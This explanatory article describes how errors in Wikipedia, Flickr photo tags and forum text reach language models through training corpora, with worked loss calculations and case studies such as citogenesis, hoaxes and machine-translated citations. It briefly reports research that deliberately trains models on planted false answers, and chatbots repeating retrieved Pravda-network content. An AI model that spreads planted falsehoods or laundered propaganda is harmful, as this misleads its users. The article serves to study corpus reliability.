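# Ground truth in training corpora: how errors in Wikipedia, photo tags and discussion forums reach language models

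## What does ground truth mean for a training corpus?

A large language model is a computer program that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. A chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities. The probabilities come from training on a corpus, a very large body of text, most of it from the open web. Volunteers wrote some of its best-known parts, such as Wikipedia articles and answers to questions on discussion forums like Reddit. Many models also accept pictures, which an image encoder turns into numbers. Developers train many such encoders on photographs paired with whatever tags or captions people attached to them.

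*Ground truth* is a record of facts that someone has verified independently of the data being checked. Nobody has checked most of the material in a training corpus against the facts it describes.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that recognizes skin cancer in photographs. It can label each photograph with the result of a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Pathologists make mistakes, but the label still comes from the patient's tissue, independently of the photograph. The hospital could also collect pictures of moles from the web and use their captions as labels. Many of those captions would be right, but nobody would have checked them in a way that would reveal the wrong ones.

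An encyclopedia sentence, a photo tag and a forum reply all resemble the caption. The sentence is more likely to be true if an editor looked up its source, and the reply is more likely to be true if another user confirmed it. But the plain text in a corpus seldom shows whether anyone did this, so a researcher who wants to know how accurate the material is has to get the facts from somewhere else.

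Establishing ground truth is slow work, even on a small scale. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) built a small set of verified facts for *Layer of Truth*, a study of how false text changes a model. They took questions from an existing general-knowledge collection and added some on chemistry, mathematics and translation. They then verified every right answer independently and paired it with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille instead of Paris for the capital of France, or 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. The full set covers 212 entities, and the training runs used 52 of them. A modern corpus, by comparison, runs to trillions of tokens. A fair amount of it has no ground truth at all, since a forum reply about the nicest way to spend a weekend in Lisbon, for example, is neither true nor false.

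### What pretraining optimizes

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds in a passage from the corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that these adjustments push down is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give as the standard pretraining objective. With p(x) for the probability of a text x in the distribution behind the corpus, and q(x) for the probability that the model assigns to it, the loss is

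L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x), summed over all texts x.

The penalty −log q(x) is zero when the model gives text x a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The loss averages this penalty over texts, weighted by how often each occurs. It is lowest when the model's probabilities, q, equal the corpus frequencies, p, whether or not the texts are true.

A small example shows the consequence. Say the words "The atomic number of gold is" occur ten times in a corpus, eight times with 79 after them and twice with 78. Write q for the model's probability of 79 and 1 − q for its probability of 78, and ignore all other continuations. The average loss on this claim is then

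−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

Its derivative, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero when 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q, which gives q = 0.8. If two passages have 79 and eight have 78 instead, the same calculation gives q = 0.2.

| Model's probability for 79 (true) | Loss if the corpus has 8 true, 2 false | Loss if the corpus has 2 true, 8 false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 3.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
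| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

In both corpora, a model that is almost certain of the truth has a higher loss than one that splits its probability in the same ratio as the corpus. With the reversed counts, the almost certain model has by far the highest loss in the table.

The answer a user sees depends on how the program picks words. If it always takes the most likely continuation, the 8-to-2 corpus yields 79 every time, which is more accurate than the corpus. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, one answer in five is 78. With the counts reversed, always taking the most likely continuation gives 78 every time, while sampling gives 78 in four answers out of five. Always taking the most likely answer therefore exaggerates the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong.

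The example is idealized. It has one fixed context, two possible answers and a model flexible enough to fit the ratio exactly. In a real corpus, a fact appears in many wordings, and a model has to generalize across them. Experiments with contradictory corpora test how closely real models match such ratios.

Theory gives some reason to expect an approximate match, though a weaker one than the gold example might suggest. Kalai and colleagues consider all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. If scaling the group's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. A well-trained model should therefore put about as much total probability on the group as the training distribution does, which they call calibration. This property concerns only the group's total at one threshold, so it doesn't guarantee a match for gold in particular.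 Their proofs also assume a corpus without errors. If the corpus does contain errors, a model with this property is calibrated to a distribution that includes them.

### Belief, representation, post-training, retrieval

The gold example also gives a way to say what a model "believes" without any claim about consciousness. *Model belief*, here, is a measurable preference for one version of a claim over its rivals. Churina and colleagues compute it as the difference between two logarithms:

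ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

A positive value means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The ideal value is ln(0.8/0.2), about +1.39, for the 8-to-2 corpus and about −1.39 for the reversed corpus. When an answer has several tokens, the researchers add up the tokens' log probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so a longer answer tends to score lower just because it is longer. The comparison is cleanest for pairs of equal length, such as 79 and 78.

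A model's preference between two answers also captures only part of what it writes when it answers freely. In the same experiments, typically 25 to 35 percent of the freely generated answers matched neither candidate or expressed no clear preference.

Researchers read a model's beliefs, in this sense, from its output. A *representation* is the internal numerical state behind that output, in which the model encodes a word, an image or a claim. In a language model, it consists of long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer as the model processes the text.

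Before releasing a chatbot, companies usually put it through *post-training*, which is further training on instructions, human ratings or checked answers. This makes the model's output probabilities follow corpus frequencies less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities agreed well with how often it was right, but they agreed less well after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that adjusts a model according to scores for its answers. The arithmetic of the gold example therefore applies to pretrained base models, and only indirectly to the products that most people use.

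Many chatbots can also use *retrieval*, which means searching the web when a user asks a question and adding the pages found to the model's input. If one of those pages gives the atomic number of gold as 78, the model may well copy it, even if every document in its training corpus gave 79. Removing the page can change the answer, even though the model itself stays the same. An answer copied from a retrieved page is therefore evidence about the page and the search engine, but reveals almost nothing about training. This also applies to correct answers, since an accurate page can hide an error the model learned in training.

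Careful tests first rule out the possibility that a chatbot copied an error from a web page it looked up. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. They recorded that none of the models had searched the web, so readers can exclude bad web pages retrieved during the test as the source of the errors.

### Kinds of error

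Errors in a corpus arise in different ways, which affects what a model does with them. A *random error* follows no pattern that a model could predict. For example, one person swaps two digits and gives Einstein's birth year as 1897 instead of 1879, and another makes a different mistake. A *coherent error* is one false rule or story that runs through many documents, such as the claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye.

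An error of *omission* involves no false statement. For example, people tag a snapshot "birthday" and "cake" but leave out the window behind the table. Both tags are correct, but they are a poor record of what is in the room. Researchers call this gap between what is present and what people choose to mention *reporting bias*.

*Outdated* statements were once correct. A developer trains on a *snapshot*, a copy of a source at one moment, and the source keeps changing afterwards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, dates that model's copy of Wikipedia to March 2023. India overtook China as the world's most populous country the following month, according to United Nations estimates. The web pages in the same corpus run to the end of 2024, so the corpus probably contains both the old claim and the new one, much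 as 78 and 79 both appear in the example.

A *deliberate* error is a falsehood that somebody plants. Churina and colleagues did this for research by writing their wrong answers in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, academic papers and social media, then training models on the text. "Deliberate" describes a motive, so this class overlaps with the others. For example, a planted claim that many pages repeat is also a coherent error.

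Random and coherent errors need separate names because they can lead a model to different answers at the same error rate. In a corpus with ten mentions of a fact, four might be right and six wrong. If the six wrong ones are random and all different, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true version a probability of 0.4 and each false one 0.1, so the most likely answer is true even though most of the mentions are false. If the six wrong ones agree with each other, their version gets 0.6 and becomes the most likely answer. The error rate is 60 percent in both cases, so even a good estimate of the share of false statements in a corpus isn't enough to predict what a model trained on it will answer.

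All of these are errors in the data. An *inherited error* is a false output that repeats one of them. Kalai and colleagues describe such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" and give conspiracy theories as an example. But models also produce falsehoods that no document contained, and they prove that a base model would do so even after training on an error-free corpus. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Three different dates look much more like guessing than repeating a false source.

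They do not settle it, though, because a corpus with several conflicting wrong dates could produce the same scatter. Searching the corpus for the false statement is the better test, but it requires access to the corpus.

### How much of the three sources goes in

Most developers do not even publish the proportions. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases up to August 2026. In 27 cases the developers had released little beyond the finished model, and in 14 they had also provided substantial access to training code and data resources. Only three of the 41 met the criterion for breaking down the pretraining data by domain, and none of the 27 did. Later releases were often less specific than earlier ones: the report on Meta's first Llama model named its sources and how heavily it sampled each, and its successors have no equivalent. (A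 failure in the audit means that the documentation fell short of a fixed standard. Some of these developers did publish partial figures.)

*Olmo 3* is among the better-documented exceptions. Its pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent are web pages, 13.6 percent scientific PDFs and 6.9 percent computer code. Wikipedia and its textbook project, Wikibooks, together make up 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent. The developers used about two thirds of the 3.7 billion Wikipedia and Wikibooks tokens available, but included mathematical web pages more than four times over. They chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixes and using the results to predict which mix would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. The calculation did not directly include the accuracy of each source.

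In this mix, any forum pages and any copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites are counted only as web pages. Both sources are used again in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training. In that stage, 5.9 percent of the tokens are multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit posts and their comments, and 3.0 percent are reading-comprehension questions that another model wrote about Wikipedia passages. Across both stages, identifiable text from or based on each source makes up roughly 0.1 percent of the tokens. That share may understate their influence, since the report cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

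The second model can also introduce or remove errors. The developers concluded that the Reddit questions were useful because of a gain of about three points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, but that gain does not establish that the answers are true.

Other mixes are very different. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a research project with small models, Wikipedia makes up 6.0 percent of the corpus and Reddit 11.9 percent. The corpus contains 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, close to what the Olmo developers had available, but it is a hundred times smaller than theirs overall. English Wikipedia is limited in size, so its share falls as the rest of a corpus grows.

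Other reports use categories too coarse for a comparison. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedia text with news and articles in a residual row. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents each dataset in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens, but its summary categories combine wiki text with academic writing.

Law and licensing also affect each source's share of a corpus. Wikipedia's license permits reuse, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes eight Wikimedia wikis. Reddit changed its policy in 2023, and Shi, Bhagia and colleagues note in *FLEXOLMO* (2025) that the Reddit posts and comments in their training data can no longer be downloaded without restriction.

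Photo tags reach a model through its image encoder, not its training text. Developers commonly train the encoder to match each picture with its own caption rather than with the captions of other pictures.

| Source | Who writes | For what purpose | Who corrects | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | To summarize published sources for readers | Any reader who edits; administrators | As a dated copy, 0.04% of pretraining tokens in *Olmo 3* (with Wikibooks); as questions about its passages, 3.0% of midtraining tokens; as uncounted copies on other websites |
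| Photo tags | Photographers and others who post pictures | To find, share or promote their own pictures | Mostly the person who posted the picture | As pairs of image and text for image encoders; no part of a text mix |
| Discussion forums | Users who ask and answer | To get help, give advice, argue or joke | The author; moderators; other users, through replies and votes | Inside web pages, share unknown; as questions rewritten from Reddit, 5.9% of midtraining tokens in *Olmo 3* |

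## How accurate is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's editors require claims to be *verifiable*, meaning that a reader can check them against a published source with a reputation for accuracy. They do not promise that an article is true. Editors may not add something merely because they know it or found it through their own research. The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because volunteers can look up a book or a newspaper report but have no practical way to judge whether a stranger using a pseudonym is an expert.

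Most verifiable statements are presumably also true, but when a published source is wrong, Wikipedia's verifiability rule leads editors to follow the source. In 2009, someone gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, in its Wikipedia article. The correct year was 1989. The BBC repeated the error in 2011, and editors then had trouble removing it because they normally treat the BBC as reliable. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but readers can't look up a private reply. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported on the error in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

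For several years, then, checking the watch article against its sources would have found no error. Measuring how often Wikipedia is wrong requires evidence beyond an article's own sources. Journalists at a scientific journal consulted experts, and a Stanford research group later searched for contradictions between articles.

### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 Nature published a comparison of science entries in Wikipedia and on the website of Encyclopædia Britannica. The journal's news staff sent 50 pairs of entries to experts in the relevant fields. Each expert reviewed one pair without knowing which entry came from which encyclopedia, and 42 returned usable reviews. From these, the reporters counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Only eight of the faults were serious, such as a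 misinterpretation of an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The worst entry was on Dmitry Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table. A historian who had written a book about him found 19 errors in Wikipedia's version and 8 in Britannica's.

Newspapers around the world reported that Wikipedia was almost as accurate as Britannica. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) disputed this at length and called on *Nature* to fully retract its comparison of the two encyclopedias. The journal refused in a published reply (Nature, 2006).

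The dispute was partly about wording. The journal had written that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, while the company pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies, and both descriptions fit the same error counts. The company also complained that the journal had counted trivial and fundamental mistakes alike. That is a fair criticism of the totals, but the article also counted serious errors separately.

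A more substantial objection was that nobody had verified the reviewers' claims. One reviewer, for example, corrected Britannica's spelling of the Italian town of Crotone to "Crotona", and the journal recorded an error, although the U.S. Board on Geographic Names prefers Britannica's spelling. Nature conceded that it had not checked such claims, but argued that the reviewers did not know which text was which, so their mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias alike. This is a reasonable defense of the comparison but not of the absolute numbers, because an unknown share of the 285 reported faults were reviewers' mistakes.

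Blind review does less to address Britannica's complaint about excerpts, because cutting an article creates omissions whether or not the reviewer knows its source. The expert on lipids received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and listed omissions that the rest of the article covered. The text on the aldol reaction (a way of joining carbon compounds) combined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking phrase that, according to Britannica, the journal's staff had written. The journal answered that it had shortened a small number of entries from both encyclopedias to make the lengths comparable. If Britannica's entries needed more cutting than Wikipedia's, the count was unfair to Britannica, but neither side published the figures needed to check this.

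Even if every count were right, the result would be hard to apply to a training corpus. The reporters did not count the statements in each entry, so four faults could mean four in 40 statements or four in 400. The comparison also covered only 42 science topics, when Wikipedia was four years old. Editors of both encyclopedias corrected some of the entries within months.

### Searching for contradictions

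Twenty years later, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions between articles, a method that needs no subject experts. If two articles contradict each other, at least one is normally wrong, and a careful reader can notice the contradiction without knowing which article is wrong.

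The unit of analysis is the *atomic fact*, a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense on its own. An atomic fact is inconsistent if some set of passages in the corpus refutes it, and consistent if no such set exists. Consistency is hard to prove because nobody can read all of Wikipedia to rule out a contradiction.

Ordinary fact-checking programs avoid this problem by assuming that the corpus is consistent. They stop searching once they find a passage that supports or refutes the claim. Semnani and colleagues give the example of the French title Duke of Châtellerault. A summary table in Wikipedia dated the title's creation to 1492, so a program that consulted the table would have marked that date as correct. But the text of the same article gives 1515 as the year the title was created for François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492.

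The Stanford system, CLAIRE, keeps looking. It uses a language model, in most of the tests OpenAI's GPT-4o, to alternate between reasoning and searching:

1. The model reads the atomic fact and writes a search query.
2. A search program returns 15 passages, tables or summary boxes from Wikipedia, and the model looks for conflicts with the fact.
3. If two people or places might share a name, the model gathers more context to tell them apart. If a passage depends on a technical term, it asks for a short explanation.
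4. What the model has found so far shapes the next query, for up to ten steps.
5. At the end, it gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and lists the evidence for a person to check.

One contradiction in the dataset that the group built with CLAIRE concerns the architect Lúcio Costa. The article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age as 29 when he received a government commission in 1936. Costa's article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. Neither article looks wrong by itself, so a reader would have to find both and calculate his age to notice the conflict.

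To estimate how common such cases are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 37.6 and 121.9 million facts.

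The paper describes 3.3 percent as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. Human checking removed false alarms but could not add contradictions CLAIRE had missed, so any misses would make the figure too low. Sampling error, however, could make it either too high or too low. A more cautious lower bound is 1.6 percent, with 3.3 percent as the best estimate of what CLAIRE can find.

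Nor is it an error rate. Write a for the share of facts that are false and contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, b for the share that are false and contradicted nowhere, and c for the share that are true but contradicted by a false statement. Then, leaving aside conflicts in which neither statement is false,

inconsistency rate = a + c

error rate = a + b

CLAIRE estimates only a + c. Costa's correct date of birth belongs to c, so it would count as inconsistent if it were sampled. If half of the contradicted statements were false, a would be about 1.65 percent, and the error rate would be 1.65 percent plus b. The search doesn't measure b, which could well be larger than a. Many statements appear in Wikipedia only once, so there is nothing to contradict them, and a false statement that editors have copied from one article to another is consistent with its copies.

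The paper also compares subjects, giving inconsistency rates of 17.7 percent for history, 16.9 percent for everyday life and 5.6 percent for mathematics. These rates cover facts that CLAIRE flagged as potentially inconsistent, without human confirmation. They are also hard to reconcile with the main sample, in which CLAIRE flagged 6.3 percent of facts overall, because nine of the ten subjects in the paper's chart have higher rates than that. History may really be less consistent than mathematics, since it has more dates to get wrong, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

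### What contradictions do to benchmarks

Researchers often use Wikipedia to decide which answers are correct when they test language models, so contradictions within Wikipedia can affect the tests. FEVEROUS is a widely used collection of claims that people labeled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that another part of Wikipedia contradicts 7.3 percent (±0.5 points) of the claims labeled as supported. The paper's summary applies this figure to FEVEROUS examples in general, but the analysis covers only the supported claims. An annotator who had opened a different article could have labeled the same claim as refuted.

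AmbigQA, a collection of questions and answers, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each question was meant to have a single answer in Wikipedia. The researchers turned the question-and-answer pairs into statements and found that 4.0 percent, plus or minus 1.1 points, conflicted with something else in the corresponding version of Wikipedia. A model that learned the conflicting answer would be marked wrong, even if that answer were true.

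Most existing collections of false claims were made by altering true sentences. For a more realistic test, the Stanford group built WIKICOLLIDE, a set of 955 facts from Wikipedia that people labeled as consistent or inconsistent. The group began with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors regard as especially important, and used a model to split a sample of the text into 89,300 atomic facts. An automatic filter removed every fact for which it found no sign of a conflict, which left 1,880. Annotators then discarded facts that misrepresented their source paragraph. Of the 955 that remained, 331 (34.7 percent) were inconsistent. This share is much higher than 3.3 percent because the filter had already removed the facts with no sign of a conflict.

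Of the 331 contradictions, 54.7 percent involve numbers, and 23.0 percent of the total are off by a single unit, often a year. Another 17.5 percent are logical conflicts, and in 10.6 percent the articles define a term differently, so both statements may be defensible. It is also unclear whether rounding should count as a contradiction. One article gives Half Dome's height above the floor of Yosemite Valley as 4,800 feet, while two other passages give 4,737 feet. The paper's illustration treats this as a contradiction, though 4,800 could just as well be a rounded figure.

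The main measure of how well a program finds contradictions in this set is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent. CLAIRE reached 75.1 percent on the test portion, compared with 73.0 and 72.2 percent for two simpler methods. When it had to give a yes-or-no verdict, CLAIRE was right 69.3 percent of the time. A program that called every fact consistent would have been right 59.0 percent of the time.

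These results are for hard cases, since the filter had already removed the facts that nothing seemed to contradict. They are also for GPT-4o, and current models may well do better. Typical mistakes were confusing people who share a name, comparing figures from different years, and treating one person's opinion as contradicting another's.

In the random sample, 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags were wrong. A bot that rewrote every flagged sentence would therefore have changed almost as many sound facts as contradicted ones. Even in the confirmed cases, it would have had no way to determine which of the two versions to keep, so a person still has to check the original sources.

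CLAIRE looks more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors, with a median of 2,124 edits, each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with a browser extension that ran CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it. The researchers had picked articles that each contained several contradictions, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary page. Some editors complained that the system was slow and raised false alarms. The experiment suggests that these contradictions survive partly because people can't find them, since an editor who knows the Niemeyer article well has no particular reason to look up Costa's birthday.

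### Hoaxes

The errors described so far could be honest mistakes, but a hoax is a deliberate error in the sense of the previous section. On Wikipedia, a hoax is often an entire article about something that does not exist. For *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) gathered 311 hoax articles from earlier research and Wikipedia's own lists, combined them with genuine articles on similar subjects, and trained language models to tell the two apart. They found that this was feasible from the text alone but hard, partly because many hoaxers follow Wikipedia's style rules. The articles' edit histories gave better results.

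That finding matters for training because a corpus normally contains an article's text without the record of who changed it and when, so a developer who works from plain text lacks the more useful evidence. The collection can't show how many hoaxes a corpus contains, though, because all 311 are hoaxes that somebody caught, and the most convincing ones may still be on Wikipedia.

One that lasted for years was the biography of Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the electric toaster. As Input, an online technology magazine, described it, the article was fairly plausible, had a handful of citations and was made up from start to finish. The same magazine mentions a woman who wrote long stretches of invented Russian history for the Chinese edition. (How quickly editors remove false text is a question for a later section.)

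News outlets repeated the toaster hoax, and Wikipedia later cited some of their reports. The hoax then nominally met Wikipedia's verifiability standard.

### When the press copies Wikipedia

Wikipedia's rules do not allow editors to cite Wikipedia. A newspaper that copies from it without saying so defeats this rule, since editors can then cite the newspaper. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in his web comic xkcd in 2011, and Wikipedia volunteers keep a list of incidents. On the list's talk page, an editor proposed including an incident only if the false claim first appeared in an article without a citation, an outside source then repeated it, and a later version of the article cited that source.

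The Wikipedia article on the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen seems to be an early case of circular sourcing. According to *Sacha Baron Cohen Wikipedia Entry Creates Circular References*, a post by Lantrix on the technology forum Slashdot, an anonymous user added a claim that he had worked at the bank Goldman Sachs. Three days later, the British newspaper *The Independent* published a piece that mentioned the job, and the Wikipedia article then cited the newspaper. The dates make it likely that the newspaper copied the claim from Wikipedia, but they don't prove it.

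A false claim about Joe Streater spread widely even without the final step. In the 1978–79 season, gamblers connected to the Mafia paid members of the Boston College basketball team to manipulate the margins of their games. Streater had played 11 games for the college the season before and then left, so he was not on the team at the time. Ben Koo, the owner of the sports media site Awful Announcing, traced how Streater came to be linked to the scheme anyway.

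On 12 August 2008 an anonymous user opened the Wikipedia article on the scandal and inserted Streater's name in five places, next to the names of players who had really taken part. The user's internet address belonged to the network of a charity in Massachusetts, but Koo could not find out who the user was or why they did it. The same user later deleted information and references from the article. From September 2008 the article carried a warning at the top that it cited no sources, but Streater's name stayed in it for more than six years.

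In that time the Associated Press repeated the claim in a story that ESPN, Yahoo and *The Seattle Times* ran. The claim also appeared on fan blogs, in a slideshow on the sites of dozens of newspapers and broadcasters, and in a presentation that warned student athletes about gambling. *Sports Illustrated* repeated it too, although the magazine had published the gangster Henry Hill's original confession, which named three players but not Streater.

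Koo had repeated the claim himself. In a review of a television documentary about the scandal, he said the film had left out one of the four players involved. A former member of the team wrote to tell him that Streater had not been there. Koo was skeptical at first because so many articles agreed. He then checked the college's season rosters, read older coverage and contacted David Porter, an Associated Press reporter who had written a book about the affair. Porter had also noticed the name over the years and could not explain it. Koo found no mention of Streater's involvement from before the edit, which is strong evidence that the claim began there, though a web search can miss old print sources.

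People on message boards had occasionally pointed out that Streater was not on the team. Others dismissed the objection by citing all the articles that named him, treating copies of the same claim as independent sources.

The case only partly meets the talk page's test. Koo shows that many outlets repeated an uncited edit, but when he reported this, the Wikipedia article cited no sources, so it did not cite any of those outlets.

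This difference hardly matters for a language model, because every document that repeats the falsehood adds to its frequency in the corpus, as with the wrong atomic number of gold. Developers usually delete near-identical pages, which would catch most reprints of the Associated Press story but probably not the blog posts that paraphrased it. A single edit had become a coherent error, in the previous section's terms, and removing Streater's name from Wikipedia did not correct the other pages.

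### Machine translation

Language models now write some of the text in Wikipedia. The best-documented problems come from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people a monthly stipend to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages, using language models for most of the translation. The news site 404 Media reported on the results in *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*.

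Translating Wikipedia articles can introduce sourcing errors. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked a draft translation about the La Bourdonnaye family, who were French nobles, and found that it cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The page does not mention the family. Other translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source, and the one about the French Senate election of 1879 had whole paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Lebleu took the first few translations on a list rather than selecting bad ones, but so small a check can't establish an error rate for the more than 1,500 articles that OKA says it has published.

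The working conditions may have contributed to the errors. OKA advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. The group instructed translators to paste an article's introduction into a chatbot, review its suggestions and leave the content alone unless they had checked it. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that translators earn an hourly wage and have no fixed quota. He acknowledged that errors occur and said that in some problem cases, people had produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked.

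In 2026 the editors decided against banning the project. Under their new restrictions, an OKA translator who has received four justified warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support will be blocked without further notice after one more example. Other editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each piece, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA now requires translators to run each draft through a second language model that compares it with the original. This comparison should be able to catch an added sentence or a swapped footnote, but it can't catch an error in the original article, which a good translation will reproduce.

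These restrictions apply only to OKA's translators, which Zimmermann thinks is unfair. Their narrow scope also limits their effect, since any other volunteer can paste an article into a chatbot.

False citations of this kind are a problem for Wikipedia because it relies on verifiability. They are harder to notice than missing footnotes, for which Wikipedia has a standard notice, like the one on the Boston College article. If a false citation gives a real book and page number, someone has to check the book to discover the error.

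### Links to the Pravda network

A citation can also accurately represent an unreliable source. The Pravda network, for example, consists of several hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin news, much of it machine-translated. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding 1,907 links to 162 of these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

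The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together almost four fifths of the total. English Wikipedia, with its millions of articles, had 133. Many of the pages were biographies or chronologies of the war in Ukraine, and editors had been adding links faster since the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

DFRLab counted links, not false statements. An editor may have cited one of these sites for a correct fact, such as the date of a battle or a politician's birthplace. DFRLab worries about laundering, in which claims from sanctioned Russian state media, such as RT and Sputnik, reach Wikipedia through a site with another name. Laundering could have happened through these links, but the count doesn't show how often it did.

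The researchers also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about material from the network. The chatbots repeated it without warning that the sites belonged to an influence operation. Some answers linked directly to the network's pages, which suggests that the chatbots retrieved the pages while answering. The test therefore can't show that the models had learned anything from Wikipedia's citations in training.

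Wikipedia in Bashkir, a language of the southern Urals, had 28 links to the network, and the Tatar edition had 25. The French edition, which has many times as many articles as either, also had 28. The same number of doubtful sources makes up a much larger share of a small encyclopedia, which usually has fewer editors to notice them. The 3.3 percent estimate can't be applied to these small editions, because Semnani and colleagues sampled only English Wikipedia and did not look for contradictions between languages.

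## What do photo tags record, and what do models learn from them?

Anyone can check many of a photograph's tags just by looking at it, so tags are easier to audit than encyclopedia articles. However, the person who wrote them usually did not intend to describe the whole picture.

*Why we tag* (Ames and Naaman, 2007) found that the users it studied on the photo-sharing site Flickr tagged pictures for both personal and social purposes. Photographers want to find their own pictures again, and many also want strangers to find them. For either purpose, "Crete" or "wedding" is more useful than "sky". *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (Izadinia, Farhadi and colleagues, 2014) counted the tags on 99.3 million Flickr photos and found "travel" on 1.2 million. Years and camera brands, such as "2011" and "nikon", were also among the most frequent tags.

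These habits lead to three kinds of fault. A tag can be wrong, like "dog" on a picture of a wheel, or missing, like "sky" on most pictures that show sky. It can also be true but name something that isn't visible, such as the camera. A program that sees only the picture can learn very little from a tag like "nikon".

To measure the first two faults, Izadinia and colleagues used NUS-WIDE, a set of 269,642 Flickr pictures that students had labeled for 81 concepts. When a concept applied to a picture, the uploader had supplied the tag 38 percent of the time. The rate was 94 percent for "cat" and 2 percent for "person". When a concept did not apply, the uploader had supplied the tag about 1 percent of the time, yet only 62 percent of the tags present were correct.

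Those two figures are compatible because so few of the 81 concepts apply to any one picture. The average picture had 1.3 of the 81 tags, about 0.8 of them true and 0.5 false. Since users supplied 38 percent of the tags that applied, 0.8 true tags imply that about two concepts applied to the average picture, which leaves 79 that could be tagged falsely.

The figures are rough because many "false" tags used a word in a different sense than the students did, such as "cat" on a picture of a tiger, and because the students made mistakes. In one part of the set, they marked 431 pictures as showing cars but only 177 of these as showing vehicles. The 62 percent figure may well understate how accurate the tags are.

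### What a tag predictor learns about the sky

Suppose 1,000 photos show sky and 50 of them carry the tag "sky". A program learns to predict the tag from the picture, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the tagged ones from the rest. If it gives each photo a probability q, the average loss is

−0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q).

The calculation is the same as for the atomic number of gold, and the loss is lowest at q = 0.05. A calibrated predictor therefore gives "sky" a probability of 0.05 even when the photo certainly shows sky. This is a good estimate of how likely the uploader was to write "sky", but it is only one-twentieth of the correct probability that the photo shows sky.

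Comparing scores for different tags is just as misleading. At the average Flickr rates, a calibrated predictor would give a photo of a person with a cat 0.94 for "cat" and 0.02 for "person".

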